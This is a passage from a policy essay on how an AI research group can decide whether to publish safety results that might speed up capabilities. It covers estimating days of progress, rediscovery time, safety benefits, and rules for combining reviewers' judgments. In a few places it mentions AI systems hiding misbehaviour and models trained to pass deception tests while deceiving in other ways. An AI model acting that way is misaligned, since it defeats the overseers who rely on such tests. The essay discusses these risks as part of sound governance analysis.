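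Models do much better where an experiment has a measurable result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead. But in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that some of the test might have leaked to the model, and thought the test might measure experimental design more than research taste as a whole.

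None of these tests asked a model how much a publication would speed up capabilities. *TastyBench* (2025) came closer by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gain citations. Models of that time were quite bad at it, and its creators suspected that citations were a flawed measure. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine learning proposals to test whether models can recognise sound methods, but a paper with sound methods can still be dangerous to publish.

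Asking more AI models adds less than asking more people, because copies of one model make nearly the same errors. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.95, averaging ten copies reduces the squared individual error by only 4.5%. Models from different companies may be less alike, but they learn from much of the same text. A group shouldn't give models a vote or treat their agreement as confirmation.

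AI models can still help with the parts of a review that someone can check. A model can search for earlier work that a reviewer missed and for places where a reviewer misread the file. These two problems together caused about a quarter of the disagreements in *TASTE*. A model can also stand in for the developer the team is worried about. The team could give an AI agent a description of the diagnostic and a small training task, then measure how much computing the agent saves. A large saving would be real evidence of risk, but a failure would be weaker evidence of safety because a developer would have more time and larger models.

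If the model runs on an AI developer's servers, however, asking it for a review means sending that company an unpublished result. The company may promise not to train on the text, but it is still among those with the most to gain from reading it. The group should use a model it can run on its own machines to review anything it might withhold.

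## Estimating how much a release would speed up capabilities and safety

The question "How much would this speed up capabilities, and how much safety?" is hard for even a well-chosen reviewer to answer usefully. One person may answer "slightly" and mean two days, while another means two months. The group will learn more from narrower questions, each about something a reviewer may know. The table lists these questions, with invented answers for the 5% diagnostic.

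| Question | Capabilities | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it help someone who uses it? | 5% less compute per training run | Teams that look for misleading behaviour work 10% faster |
| Who would read it, and would they use it? | 40% chance that leading developers adopt it | About 40 researchers |
| How soon would they have it anyway? | 8 months | 8 months |
| What larger advance might it lead to? | A much cheaper way to train, with a 1% chance | A way to detect other unwanted behaviour, with a 5% chance |

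Reviewers need to estimate how much a release would speed up safety as carefully as they estimate how much it would speed up capabilities. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "relative progress problem", in which work meant to make AI safer advances capabilities more than it advances safeguards. The paper advises governments and foundations that fund such work to consult outside experts about it. A reviewer who estimates only the speedup to capabilities can't tell whether a release has this problem.

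The second answer depends most on the form of release. A developer who adopts the diagnostic saves 5% however they heard of it, but is much more likely to adopt it after downloading working code than after reading a paper about misleading behaviour.

### Three routes from safety work to capabilities

A reviewer first has to say how the result would help developers, because the three routes that Hobbhahn and Chan describe in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* need different estimates.

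The effect of a direct insight is the easiest to estimate, because developers can use the insight as it stands and the team can measure what it saves. The diagnostic is this kind of result. The closest case Hobbhahn and Chan knew of in interpretability was SoLU, a change to a model's artificial neurons that made them easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance but didn't make the model better.

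When the result is a tool, such as a method that reliably detects whether a model has learned a concept, the reviewer has to estimate how much time the tool saves and how much of the research that improves AI depends on the experiments it speeds up.

The remaining route, in which a finding gives someone else an idea, is the hardest to foresee. The best-known example is Anthropic's research on induction heads, published in 2022. These are components of a transformer that find where the current word appeared earlier in a text and copy what followed it. If "Marie Curie" appears near the start, an induction head helps the model write "Curie" the next time it reaches "Marie". Anthropic found that induction heads form over a short period early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier parts of the text.

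This research had motivated the two capabilities papers Hobbhahn and Chan knew of. It was useful to people who wanted to replace the transformer, which needs a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every word with every other. Designs that needed less computation existed but were worse at language, and induction gave researchers a small test of what those designs lacked. The designers of H3 (2022) found that earlier designs did badly on this test, and built one that did well. Hyena (2023), the design mentioned earlier, matched a transformer while using 20% less training compute, in experiments with small models and texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

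The effect on the pace of AI is less clear. The best-known language models of the next few years were still transformers. Mamba (2023) also used an induction test, and AI21 Labs built Mamba layers into a commercial model the following year. But H3 had also used an older recall test that did not come from interpretability research, and it might have ended up with a similar design without Anthropic's work. The research clearly influenced capabilities work, but it probably had little effect on when AI systems reached any given level of ability.

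Guest and colleagues list further routes that a reviewer could miss by considering only technical uses. Alignment work makes existing systems more useful, which can speed up research directly. It can also increase interest in building more capable systems. The dispute over human feedback was largely about such effects. They matter much less for a diagnostic that customers never see, so a reviewer can usually cover them in one sentence.

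### Days of progress as a unit

Reviewers need a common unit to compare results that work by different routes. Days of progress in methods is a convenient one. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability r-fold each year. After t years, developers need only 1/rᵗ of the original compute. A result that saves a fraction f leaves them needing 1 − f of it. Setting these equal gives the time that ordinary progress would take to produce the same saving:

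t = ln(1/(1−f)) / ln(r)

For the diagnostic, f is 0.05. If r is 3, then t is 0.0513 / 1.0986 = 0.0467 years, or about 17 days. With a 40% chance of adoption, the expected effect is about 7 days.

AI becomes more capable both because methods improve and because developers buy more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If methods improve 3-fold a year at the same time, the combined effect is 12.3-fold, and dividing by ln(12.3) instead of ln(3) gives 7.5 days. That is how much sooner AI would reach a given level of ability if the diagnostic were certain to be adopted. With a 40% chance of adoption, the expected speedup is 3 days. Reviewers can compare release options in days of progress in methods or days of combined progress, but they all have to use the same measure. The figures below are days of progress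 in methods.

The unit also applies to tools. If a tool makes one kind of experiment 20% faster, and those experiments make up a tenth of the research that improves methods, that research speeds up by about 2% overall, which saves about 5 days over eight months.

For an idea, a reviewer also has to guess how likely the work built on it is to succeed and how much of that work to credit to the idea. Hyena's 20% saving would have sped up capabilities by 74 days if it had held for large models and every leading developer had adopted it. A reviewer who gave that a 10% chance, and credited a quarter of the design to induction heads, would put the effect of Anthropic's research through Hyena at about 2 days. The figure of a quarter is very hard to defend, but writing it down at least lets others object to it.

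### Which rate of progress to use

A threefold efficiency gain each year is near the middle of older estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running openly available models to estimate that their methods become about 3 times as efficient each year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. But published estimates vary widely, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

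The most recent estimate, from October 2026, is about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale), with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled one estimate based on the cost of running models with three based on training. Tadepalli mainly wanted to know how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run, so the figure isn't ideal for a result that saves training compute.

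Estimates for training alone are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They measured how ability rises with training compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, then credited better methods with any gains in newer models that compute could not explain. This gave an improvement of about 6-fold a year, though estimates from individual generations ranged from 4-fold to 20-fold. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* gives a rough best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

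MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. The 60-fold rate comes from a weighted average, and the author expected the true rate to be nearer 20-fold. Catch-up progress is the relevant kind if the developers most likely to adopt a result are trying to catch up with the leaders.

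| Source of the rate | Fold per year (range) | Value of a 5% saving (range) | At a 40% chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 3 | 17 days | 7 days |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 20 days (45 to 9) | 8 days |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | 10 days (no upper limit to 5) | 4 days |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 8 days (27 to 5) | 3 days |
| MIRI | 60 | 5 days | 2 days |

When methods improve at a faster rate, the same saving equals fewer days, because developers would soon have made up the difference anyway. At a rate of 1, methods aren't improving and the formula has no finite answer. The central estimates differ by a factor of about four, which is large but manageable. The group should choose one rate before the review and give it to every reviewer, since a reviewer's own estimate of r would otherwise look like an opinion about the diagnostic.

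One of Tadepalli's four estimates is far lower than the rest. It counts only improvements that help small and large models equally, and puts their combined effect at about 9% a year. At that rate, a 5% saving equals about 208 days of progress. The 208-day figure doesn't apply to AI as a whole, which also benefits from older ideas that work better as models grow. But the low rate suggests that new, dependable savings of 5% are less common than a rate of 6-fold or 10-fold implies. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress came from better training data.

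The formula also leaves out who gets to build powerful AI. As *The Closing Window* explains, more efficient training lets people build dangerous models on computers too small for governments to monitor. A 5% cut in training compute would have little effect on this, but a tenfold cut would have a large one, and a reviewer should note that effect separately.

Savings on running costs may also deserve extra attention. Tadepalli models a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI research done by AI keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers. In the model, this requires AI to become both more capable and cheaper to run quickly enough, and running costs fall only slightly faster than necessary. If each increase in research effort lowered running costs by about 6% less than estimated, the explosion would not happen. Tadepalli calls the data weak, so this threshold is not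 a good reason to withhold a paper, but a reviewer should at least state whether a result saves compute in training or in use.

### Rediscovery time

Publishing a result directly speeds up AI only until others would have found it anyway. If the team releases the diagnostic today and developers would otherwise have discovered it in eight months, they have a 17-day advantage during those eight months. After that, they would have been training models just as efficiently without the release. Some effects last longer, such as research done with the better models.

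A reviewer who worries about AI systems two years away should therefore ask how likely it is that nobody else will have found the result by then. If others have the same chance of finding it each month, and would take eight months on average, the chance that it is still undiscovered is 22% after one year and 5% after two. The expected effect of 7 days shrinks to about a day and a half for a level of ability a year away, and to less than half a day for one two years away. A small saving can therefore be more worrying than a large one if others would take much longer to find it.

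Past discoveries give some idea of how soon others might find a result on their own. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano points out that several people independently discovered chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out its reasoning, within two months of GPT-3's release. OpenAI had discussed it even before training the model. But few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well, so the idea didn't spread widely at first. Developers may have lacked a convincing demonstration more than the idea itself. If the same is true of the diagnostic, the team would give away more by publishing a careful experiment than by mentioning the idea.

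The compute needed for the experiments also helps indicate how many other groups could discover the result. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made half of them with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with no more compute than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Hundreds of groups can afford that. The diagnostic worked on three small models, so almost anyone in the field could test it once they had the idea. Far fewer developers could discover a result that appears only in very large models, but they are also the ones who would gain most from it.

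Reviewers have to specify whose rediscovery they mean. A company that finds the diagnostic may keep it secret, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that secret methods and proprietary data may never spread to the rest of the industry. If one leading developer already has the diagnostic, publication would help its rivals catch up without improving the best models. Publication could still speed up AI by increasing competition, but the 17-day estimate would no longer apply to that developer.

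AI agents that do research are probably shortening rediscovery times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the unaided success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, but at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs, which is the kind of work in which someone might notice a signal like the diagnostic.

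Agents seem to help less with deciding what to look for. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's findings, says that researchers credited people with every central idea behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, which would explain part of the rise in the agents' success.

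It is therefore best to ask about the idea and the experiments separately. Suppose a reviewer thinks that, without agents, developers would need 5 months to think of the diagnostic and 3 months to test it. If agents halve the testing time, the total falls from 8 months to 6.5, and the chance that the result is still undiscovered after a year falls from 22% to 16%. If agents halve both times, the total is 4 months and the chance is 5%. OpenAI's figures make it plausible that agents would halve the testing time, but they are weaker evidence that agents would also halve the time needed to think of the diagnostic, since a task of a few hours is very different from an open-ended search.

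Agents also make publication more dangerous in the short run, because a developer can have an agent read every new paper and try the promising methods overnight. Results that busy engineers would once have ignored are therefore more likely to be adopted. A reviewer who shortens the rediscovery time because of agents should also reconsider the 40% chance of adoption. The review should be dated, because the pace assumed in an estimate made in March 2026 would already have been too slow by October.

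### Estimating the benefit to safety

Authors tend to describe the safety benefit in general terms, such as "this will help researchers detect deception". A reviewer should ask which project is stuck without the result, who is working on it and what they would do in the week after publication. If nobody can name such a project, the benefit may be real but distant, and the reviewer should be as sceptical of it as of a distant harm.

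For the diagnostic, suppose that 40 researchers look for misleading behaviour in models, and that all of them would use the method and work 10% faster with it. Over the eight months before someone else published it, they would get about 24 days ahead. They would keep this lead afterwards, because the extra work would already be done. However, if their work is only a tenth of what is needed to make AI safe, and the rest goes no faster, safety as a whole gains about 2 days. If everything else is waiting for a way to detect misleading behaviour, the gain is closer to 24 days. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether the result removes a bottleneck, which the safety researcher on the panel is best placed to judge.

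Publishing a result can also reduce its safety benefit. Hobbhahn and Chan worry that developers will train models against published tests for deception, producing models that pass the tests but deceive people in other ways. Safety researchers could then lose a useful method. Reviewers should ask whether the method would still work once developers started optimising against it. If not, sharing it privately with safety researchers might be more useful than publishing it.

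The group also can't assume that AI agents will speed up capabilities and safety research equally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. It recommends that companies track how much AI helps their safety teams compared with their other teams, for example by surveying staff. These figures would help a reviewer judge whether capabilities or safety researchers would use a published result faster.

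A day of safety work and a day of lost time aren't worth the same, and their relative value changes, so one number of days can't simply be subtracted from the other. Christiano guessed that an extra day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, because more people will be working on the risks and they will have real failures to study. He thought the difference was even greater for policy, since governments respond to what AI can already do.

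Christiano thinks early investment slows later progress, so some of the lost time may also come back. For language model agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), he guessed that speeding up AI by one day would slow it by half a day later, though he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. Suppose a release loses 10 days now and 5 of them come back when each is worth twice as much. The gain then cancels the loss. If only 2 come back, the net loss equals 6 of today's days. Christiano expected less time to come back in areas that already receive heavy investment, such as efficient training, so the 2-day figure probably suits the diagnostic better.

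Safety research can't make up for some losses. If AI arrives a week sooner, legislators have a week less to prepare, and a better way to detect misleading models doesn't give that week back. It is better to keep the capabilities and safety estimates separate and ask each reviewer how many days of faster safety progress they would accept in exchange for a day of faster capabilities progress, and why.

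### Whether a safety measure only tracks capability

A team may support its claim about safety with a rising score on a safety test, but that score may rise simply because models are becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check this. It uses a standard statistical method to combine each model's scores on ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score, then measures how closely each safety test's results follow that score across many models.

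More capable models scored higher on several popular safety tests, including one of truthfulness and one of ethical judgment, whether or not anyone had worked on safety. Scores on other tests, such as those of whether a model flatters its users, did not closely follow capability. On a test of dangerous knowledge about weapons, more capable models tended to get worse safety scores because they knew more.

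A group can now make the same check with a larger set of models. Ho and colleagues built a scale that gives each model a capability score and predicts how the model should do on a particular test, though it wasn't meant for safety research. Any gap between the prediction and the actual result is something general ability doesn't explain. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that required them to interpret images. If a method raises a model's score on a safety test well above what its ability predicts, the method has probably done something besides making the model smarter. The predictions are more dependable for tests that many models have taken, so the check works poorly for a new safety test.

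Comparing different models is still only indirect evidence about a particular method. For a more direct test, the team with the diagnostic should have researchers look for planted misleading behaviour in the same models with and without the diagnostic. If they find 75% of cases with it and 60% without, the improvement can't be due to more capable models. For a method that alters the model itself, the team should compare altered and unaltered versions that score the same on ordinary tests.

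A method that makes models more capable can also improve safety, since a model that understands instructions better may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But Guest and colleagues point out that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI more useful. If a method helps safety mainly by making models more capable, developers would probably invent it without the team, so a reviewer should give the team less credit for the safety benefit.

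### What a rough estimate can and cannot do

The most serious objection to these calculations is that they miss the rare result with an enormous effect. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough in understanding superposition, the way a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. They think it could greatly improve researchers' ability to understand language models, but might also cut transformers' compute needs tenfold. At a rate of 3, a tenfold saving is worth about 765 days. Even a 1% chance that the diagnostic leads to something similar would add almost 8 days, more than the 7 days from its ordinary use.

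This is why the table at the start asks about larger advances. The answer will be unreliable, so the group should keep it separate from the estimate of ordinary use. But a reviewer who gives any figure above zero should have to describe the advance they have in mind. If they can't, the figure probably reflects general unease about AI. Most of the expected benefit can also come from an unlikely large advance, so the authors should have to describe that advance too when they claim that their result might transform safety research.

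Estimating the effects on capabilities and safety separately can be useful even if Hobbhahn and Chan are right to suspect that the two rise together. Results that do more for safety may also do more for capabilities, but the form of release can still change one effect more than the other. Suppose that publishing the diagnostic's safety findings without its training code cuts the chance of adoption from 40% to 10%, while safety researchers keep most of the benefit. The expected effect on capabilities then falls from 7 days to less than 2.

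No set of questions solves the problem of indirect effects. Nanda thinks that trying to trace them paralyses researchers, and the work on induction heads partly supports his view. Researchers can trace its influence on H3 and Hyena because their designers said what had inspired them, but after another step or two it becomes impossible to tell what would have happened anyway. Reviewers should estimate the first step and describe any later ones in words, because precise numbers for those would make the total look more reliable than it is.

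Estimating the parts separately is still better than making a single guess because it shows where reviewers disagree. Suppose one reviewer of the diagnostic expects it to save 10% on large models but gives it only a 20% chance of adoption, because engineers dislike changing their training software. Another expects a saving of 2.5% and an 80% chance of adoption. At a rate of 3, both estimates come to about 7 days, so a group that had asked only for the total would think its reviewers agreed. With separate estimates, the group could settle the disagreement about the saving by testing the diagnostic on a larger model. The release is worth 28 days if the saving is 10% and the chance of adoption is 80%, but less than 2 days if they are 2.5% and 20%.

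## From the reviewers' answers to a decision

The group has to turn the reviewers' estimates into one decision. Suppose the team with the 5% diagnostic estimates that publishing everything would speed up capabilities by 7 days, three outside reviewers estimate 5, 12 and 40 days, and the group will accept up to 14. The group can publish if it uses the reviewers' median (12 days), but not if it uses their mean (19 days) or lets any one reviewer veto a release, because the 40-day estimate is over the limit. A group that chose its rule after seeing these estimates could get whichever answer it wanted.

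The group can avoid this by working in a fixed order, which takes about two weeks:

1. Before anyone reads the file, write down the threshold, the rule for combining estimates, and who decides if the reviewers split.
2. Have each reviewer send written estimates and reasons to a coordinator who did not work on the result.
3. Share all the estimates and reasons with the reviewers, without names.
4. Hold one discussion about the largest difference.
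5. Collect revised estimates privately.
6. Apply the rule, decide, and record the reasons.

### Fixing the rule first

People who know which answer they want tend to adjust their standards to fit it. In three experiments reported in *Constructed Criteria*, participants assigned male and female applicants to stereotypically male or female jobs. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. A team that wants to publish could similarly settle on the median after seeing the reviewers' answers, since ignoring an outlier is easy to defend.

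Many clinical trials have a similar safeguard, called a data monitoring committee. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes it as a team of experts who regularly review the results and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. According to the FDA Law Blog, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may ask to see the committee's charter before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the trial begins.

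The threshold is a value judgment. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* explains that these committees usually need less evidence to recommend stopping a trial for harm than for benefit. A group can build in a similar margin because it can't undo publication. If it thinks the harm and benefit of a typical safety result would balance at about 20 days of acceleration, it might set the threshold at 14 days. The margin shouldn't be much larger, since withholding a useful result does harm too. It also helps to try the threshold on a few results the group published years ago, to see whether it would have blocked any that turned out to be harmless.

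### Separate estimates, then one discussion

Steps 2 to 5 come from research on combining expert opinions. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a coordinator sends them a summary of everyone's answers, and they answer again. The average of the last round becomes the group's estimate.

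Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the studies that tested Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate opinions in 12 studies and less accurate in two. They beat ordinary meetings by five studies to one. Many of these results were only partly favourable, and most of the studies used students and simplified versions of the method. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. So the evidence favours some structure, but a group needn't follow Delphi exactly.

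The reason to collect estimates before any discussion is that people in a meeting defer to whoever talks most. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes one of RAND's tests, which compared two groups of five graduate students on 20 factual questions, such as how many telephones there were in Africa. Anonymous questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and face-to-face discussion 7 times. Chance could easily produce that split, but other experiments at the time had results in the same direction.

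More recent tests have found that discussion helps if people make their final estimates alone. These tests used a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which is close to the steps above. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people, mostly psychologists early in their careers, how likely each of 25 published findings was to hold up when someone repeated the study. They spent about 15 minutes on each finding alone and 15 minutes discussing it in groups of five. Afterwards, 254 of their estimates were more accurate, 121 less accurate and 250 unchanged. Twenty of the 25 people improved overall.

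In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues had 76 people predict 14 measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. Of the 44 who changed a best estimate after discussion, 36 became more accurate. Six of the eight groups also improved, though only slightly. Neither study had a comparison group that reconsidered its estimates without discussion, so reconsidering alone may explain some of the gain.

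Dalkey's result probably differs from the later ones because his students had nothing to consult and were supposed to reach a consensus if they could, while the later groups had papers or data to argue about and didn't have to agree. Reviewers of a secret result are more like the later groups because each knows things the others don't. The coordinator should therefore ask them to explain their estimates and never push them towards a common figure.

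Reasons matter more than numbers at this stage. In one of Rowe and Wright's experiments, people who saw other forecasters' reasons changed their minds less than people who saw only averages, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. The coordinator should pass on the reasons from every reviewer, including those near the middle, since two people can reach the same number for different reasons. Anonymity is limited on a panel of three because anyone can guess who wrote what, but it still spares a reviewer from having to defend a number in front of someone senior.

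Reviewers should not see the team's own estimate of 7 days until they have sent their revised estimates. Rowe and Wright warn that a single figure in a question can pull answers towards it.

For the diagnostic, the written estimates soon show where the reviewers disagree. All three assumed a threefold rate of progress.

| Reviewer | Expected saving on large models | Chance of adoption | Acceleration |
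|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 5 days |
| B | 5% | 70% | 12 days |
| C | 15% | 75% | 40 days |

C has trained large models and thinks big training runs waste more time than small ones do on skills the model has already learned. A and B accepted the 5% saving the team measured on small models. So the discussion should be about the size of the saving, which an experiment might settle. If a test on a large model shows a 5% saving, C's estimate falls to 13 days and all three reviewers are under the threshold. If it shows 15%, A's estimate rises to 16 days and B's to 38, and all three are over it. In either case, the median, the mean and a veto rule would all give the same decision.

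One round of revision is usually enough for a small panel. Rowe and Wright recommend two or three rounds of estimates in all, and advise against adding more to force agreement. People also drop out between rounds, as 18 of the 76 participants in Hemming and colleagues' study did before the second round.

### Median, mean or veto

Sometimes the team can't afford the test, and the estimates stay at 5, 12 and 40. The decision then depends on the rule.

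The median protects the group's estimate from one reviewer who is careless, biased or badly informed. If C had said 400, the median would still be 12, but the mean would be 139. Such extreme answers are a real danger when people estimate unfamiliar quantities, because their errors tend to be multiples of the right answer. Dalkey found that answers to one question often differed by a factor of 10,000, with most of them low and a few extremely high. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that groups were more likely to benefit from influencing one another when their first estimates were skewed in this way, which is another reason to discuss an estimate of 40 before averaging it.

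Using the mean keeps the group from ignoring a large harm just because it seems unlikely. If the group thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right, it should expect an acceleration of 19 days. The median would be the same whether C said 15 days or 400, yet that difference may be the most important thing the panel has found. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three estimates, is a compromise. It gives 13.4 days, just under the threshold, so it would allow release. When the numbers are this close, no formula deserves much trust. Dalkey also found that the average error rose with the spread of the answers, so the eightfold range is another reason for caution.

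A veto protects the group from a danger that only one reviewer can see, but it also stops many harmless releases. Suppose each reviewer objects to a harmless result 10% of the time and misses a dangerous one 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Harmless result blocked | Dangerous result released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 30% |
| Median of three | 3% | 22% |
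| Veto by any of three | 27% | 3% |

If reviewers share their mistakes, as they partly do, both panels move closer to the first row.

A veto gives the group a strong reason to choose mild reviewers, because one strict reviewer can stop any paper, which isn't possible under the median. If the group responds by picking three reviewers who each miss a danger 60% of the time, the chance that all three miss it is 22%. That is no better than the median with the original panel, although outsiders still see a strict rule. This argument is based on incentives and has no data behind it, but it is a good reason to let someone else choose the panel wherever a veto exists.

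A lone high estimate should count most when the reviewer can describe how the harm would happen, knows something relevant that the others don't, and still holds the view after the others have responded. C meets all three conditions. C also gave the only independent opinion on the size of the saving, because A and B just repeated the team's figure, so their agreement shouldn't outweigh C's view. C's estimate of 40 should count for much less if C couldn't explain how the harm would happen, or worked for a rival racing for the same result.

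The reviewers' final estimates should count equally, because how sure a reviewer sounds is a poor basis for giving an estimate more weight. In Hemming and colleagues' study, people's ratings of their own expertise did not predict their accuracy. Confidence about a specific proposal was more informative in *TASTE*, so it may help the coordinator decide what to discuss.

A sensible rule for most groups is to go by the median unless a reviewer's estimate is more than twice the threshold and comes with a specific mechanism. In that case, the group holds back the full release until it has tested the mechanism or asked a fourth reviewer who knows about it. C's estimate of 40 is above 28, which is twice the threshold, so the group would hold back the diagnostic. C can make the group look more closely but can't block the paper permanently, so the group has less reason to avoid reviewers like C.

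### Advisory or binding

In an advisory review, the group hears the panel's views and then decides for itself whether to publish. This kind of review is easier to set up than a binding one, and it leaves responsibility with the people who will bear the consequences of the decision. Reviewers may also speak more freely when their estimate is only advice. The obvious weakness is that the group can ignore the reviewers, and it will be more tempted to do so the more it wants to publish.

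Binding review removes that temptation, as Conjecture tried to do by requiring a strong majority of outsiders to approve. But it gives power to people who lose little if they wrongly refuse. It also makes the choice of reviewers matter more to everyone involved, which brings back the problem of lenient panels.

Clinical trials combine features of both. The data monitoring committee only makes recommendations, and the trial's sponsor decides. But Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* notes that the committee should keep minutes of all its meetings and the FDA can ask for them after the trial, so a sponsor that ignored a warning would have to expect a regulator to read it.

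AI research groups have no such regulator, but they can imitate the arrangement. The group follows its written rule unless one named person overrules it in a written explanation that the reviewers can read. Wasil and colleagues similarly recommend that company leaders openly discuss disagreements with their review boards.

The same person should decide when reviewers split and the rule gives no clear answer. That person should be someone who didn't work on the result and won't gain from it, which in a six-person group probably means a board member or a researcher elsewhere. The group should agree on what happens if that person can't decide by the deadline. The best default is to publish whatever no reviewer objected to and hold the rest.

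### Outcomes between yes and no

Reviewers estimate every release option separately, so the group may find one that they all accept. Suppose the team publishes the diagnostic's findings about misleading behaviour and leaves out the training code. The reviewers now put the chance of adoption at 10%, 20% and 20%, which lowers their estimates to 2, 3 and 11 days. Even C's estimate is under the threshold, so this version could go out under any of the rules. A group should look for such an option before it argues about the full release. Partial release only works if the redaction hides the method, which someone has to check.

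Limited circulation suits a result that a few people need badly. If each of the 40 researchers who could use the diagnostic has a 99% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that they all do is 67%, so sharing it with the whole field is closer to a slow release than to secrecy. If it is shared with just five researchers whose projects are stuck without it, the chance rises to 95%. The recipients should agree to the same limits on using the result as the reviewers did.

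With an average rediscovery time of eight months, there is a 47% chance that nobody else has found the diagnostic after six months. Waiting that long therefore cuts both the expected acceleration and the benefit to safety researchers by about half. Delay makes sense only if something useful will happen in the meantime, such as the test on a large model. The group should name that event when it decides to wait, or the result may stay secret permanently without anyone having decided that it should.

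Wasil and colleagues propose a more elaborate form of delay, which they call responsive release. A research team stores its paper in a dated private archive with a short statement explaining why it is holding the paper back, and publishes both once another team reports a sufficiently similar finding. Economists already do something similar when they register an experiment's plan and keep it private until they have finished.

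Under this proposal, most of the harm has already happened by the time the team publishes. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the team has to share credit with the other team, that somebody has to judge what counts as sufficiently similar, and that safety researchers get useful findings later. To limit the delay, they suggest letting a team argue for an exemption, which the company's review board would grant or refuse.

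A company that rediscovers the result and keeps it secret never triggers the release, so safety researchers could go without the diagnostic long after developers had it. Even when the trigger works, the second paper may do harm, because independent confirmation shows developers that the method is worth adopting. An archive of results that their discoverers thought dangerous would also attract thieves far more than an economist's plan does.

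A group can decide in advance what counts as similar by writing a concrete trigger. For the diagnostic, the trigger might be any public paper that describes a signal for when to stop training on a skill and reports a saving of at least 3%. Someone then has to search for such papers every month or so.

### Deadlines, appeals and a log

Wasil and colleagues' limit of about two weeks is reasonable for a single paper, but the group also has to decide how to treat a missing answer. If it counts as approval, the group benefits from choosing busy reviewers, while counting it as an objection lets a reviewer block publication just by being too busy to reply. It is better to have a fourth reviewer ready, under the same confidentiality agreement, to take over when someone misses the deadline.

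Either side should be able to appeal once, but only with new facts and to someone who had no part in the decision. The new facts might be the authors' results from a test on a larger model, or a reviewer's news that a developer has started using something similar. If new facts weren't required, the more persistent side would usually win.

The log should record each reviewer's first and revised estimates, the saving and chance of adoption they were based on, the decision, the reasons for it, and what would change the group's mind. The group can publish how many results it sent out and how many decisions changed, and keep the rest private, just as data monitoring committees keep separate minutes for open and closed sessions.

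A year after publication, someone outside the team should check whether anybody used the result for capabilities. They can search later papers and public training code, and ask a few people who train large models. Nobody can observe how many days sooner AI reached some level of ability because of the result, so they have to check the parts of the estimate instead. For example, if a leading developer has adopted the diagnostic, B and C were closer than A, who gave adoption only a 30% chance.

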